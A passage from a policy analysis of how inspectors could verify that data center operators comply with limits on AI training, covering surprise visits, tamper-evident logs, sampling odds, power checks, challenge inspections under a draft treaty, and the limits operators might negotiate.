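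Advance notice would be even more damaging. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model so that a breakdown does not destroy weeks of work. An operator with two days' notice could save the model, move the file elsewhere, run ordinary customer requests during the visit, and resume training afterward. The run would finish a few days late, and the chance of catching it in progress would fall from 25 percent to nearly zero. Notice would do less harm to a count of the chips, because removing or bringing back thousands of them is slow and requires trucks.

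### Logs that an inspector can check later

Gun inspections can work at long intervals because the evidence lasts. A gun that disappeared from stock two years ago is still missing when the inspector arrives, and it is still listed in the dealer's log. But a finished training run at a data center may leave nothing behind except a model, which the operator can copy to another site and then delete from the original one.

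A log of the chips' work could provide lasting evidence. Software could make tampering evident by attaching to each entry a short code computed from that entry and the previous code. Changing an old entry would then change every later code. If the operator sent the latest code to an outside body every day, the operator could not secretly change earlier entries. The outside body would hold only the codes, which reveal nothing useful about the work.

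If the operator kept these logs for a year and visits were no more than a year apart, each visit could cover all the time since the last one, and the operator would gain nothing by pausing a run before the visit. If inspectors instead came on one random date in each calendar year, two visits could be almost two years apart, and the logs for about a sixth of all days would be deleted before an inspector arrived. Keeping logs for two years would close that gap. But if inspectors visited data centers as rarely as ATF visits gun dealers, most of the record would go unchecked even with two-year logs.

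Inspectors could sample the log instead of reading all of it. A 90-day run that used a whole data center would fill a quarter of the year's entries, so 11 entries chosen at random would include part of it with about 95 percent probability. Surprise visits would need to number 11 to reach the same probability. For a 28-hour run, inspectors would need to sample about 940 entries, which is a lot of work but feasible, unlike making 940 visits a year.

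The inspectors would then have to check whether the sampled entries were true. The reruns that Scher and Thiergart propose require access to the developer's code. They write that if governments come to treat AI as a military matter, that code could be among a state's most sensitive secrets. Checking power use would be less intrusive. An inspector could review the code once while measuring the chips' power use, and later check only whether the power use still matched. Scher and Thiergart expect that without this initial access, a well-funded cheat could disguise training, for example by running it 20 percent slower so that it resembled ordinary use.

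An operator could also keep some chips out of the log. Comparing electricity bills with the logged work would help inspectors detect this, since 10,000 chips running for 90 days at 1.4 kilowatts each would use about 30,000 megawatt-hours.

### What AI proposals ask for

Under Scher and Thiergart's plan, inspectors could check a random sample of the declared chips on each visit instead of finding every one. But routine visits might be too rare to catch someone moving chips in the time between inspections. Besides cameras, Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest joint monitoring of everything that passes through the gates, as nuclear arms treaties have allowed at some sites.

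The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go much further. Operators would accept continuous verification of how they used all their chips, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work. If the treaty's technical body could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Before any training run above 10²² operations, inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing.

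Scher and colleagues cite American precedents for this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and meat companies may slaughter animals only when federal inspectors are on site. Both industries are already regulated in detail by the federal government and pose dangers that the public understands.

Keeping inspectors at every site continuously would avoid the odds in the table, but it takes more than four full-time employees to keep one inspector on duty around the clock. For 500 sites, that would be about 2,100 people, nearly three times as many investigators as ATF has for all its licensees. The draft therefore lets the technical body order countries to move chips into fewer facilities if there are too many to watch. Declared sites would also have to be open to physical inspection, which might mean, for example, that inspectors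 could reach each one within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

The draft would allow challenge inspections of undeclared sites, based on credible information. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Before then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. An operator could still stop a run and delete files, but could not easily remove a large cluster. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. If a country hid one cluster among 500 plausible buildings, 20 random visits would have only a 4 percent chance of finding it, so the inspections would depend on good intelligence.

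The draft also requires the whole executive council to agree to a challenge inspection, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory despite the deadline.

American law could add another delay. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Congress implemented through a 1998 law. If an American owner refuses entry, that law requires officials to get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection. Intelligence that persuaded a foreign government might not satisfy a magistrate within 24 hours, especially if the government could not reveal its source.

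### Limits that operators might seek

No data center operator has had to bargain over inspections of this kind, but gun dealers' demands suggest that one might ask for a limit on the number of visits. A limit would do little harm if inspectors mainly counted chips and checked logs, but it would make live training easy to hide unless the dates stayed unpredictable. Operators might more readily accept a daily lottery for inspections if the law set a maximum over several years, such as five visits in five years, and allowed extra visits with a warrant. The maximum would have to leave some chance of another visit at all times, because an operator that used up the quota early would know that no more random visits were coming.

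Operators could reasonably ask for notice of visits to count chips or review logs, since technicians would need to prepare access. But advance notice would defeat the purpose of a visit meant to catch training in progress.

Data center operators would probably care most about secrecy. An inspector walking through a data center might learn how a company arranges its chips, and one who read the code could learn how it trains its models. The draft treaty would stop inspectors from removing storage devices or data from a site where they approve training. It would also let countries use more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Operators could ask for criminal penalties for leaks and the right to reject particular inspectors, such as one who had worked for a competitor. If that right were too broad, operators could use it to delay every visit.

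Many data centers also hold equipment and data belonging to customers, who would not be party to the bargain. A law could limit inspectors to the chips, logs and electricity meters unless they had a warrant for more. These written limits would also make the inspections easier to defend in court under the *Burger* test.

In 2011 about nine-tenths of the guns that inspectors first thought were missing at gun dealers turned up. A first count of a large cluster would probably produce many false alarms too, from failed chips to mistyped serial numbers, so operators could also ask for time to explain a discrepancy before facing a fine, and for a court to review any shutdown order. But a 30-day run could finish before the court ruled, so the law might let officials stop the suspected work immediately and compensate the operator if they turned out to be wrong.
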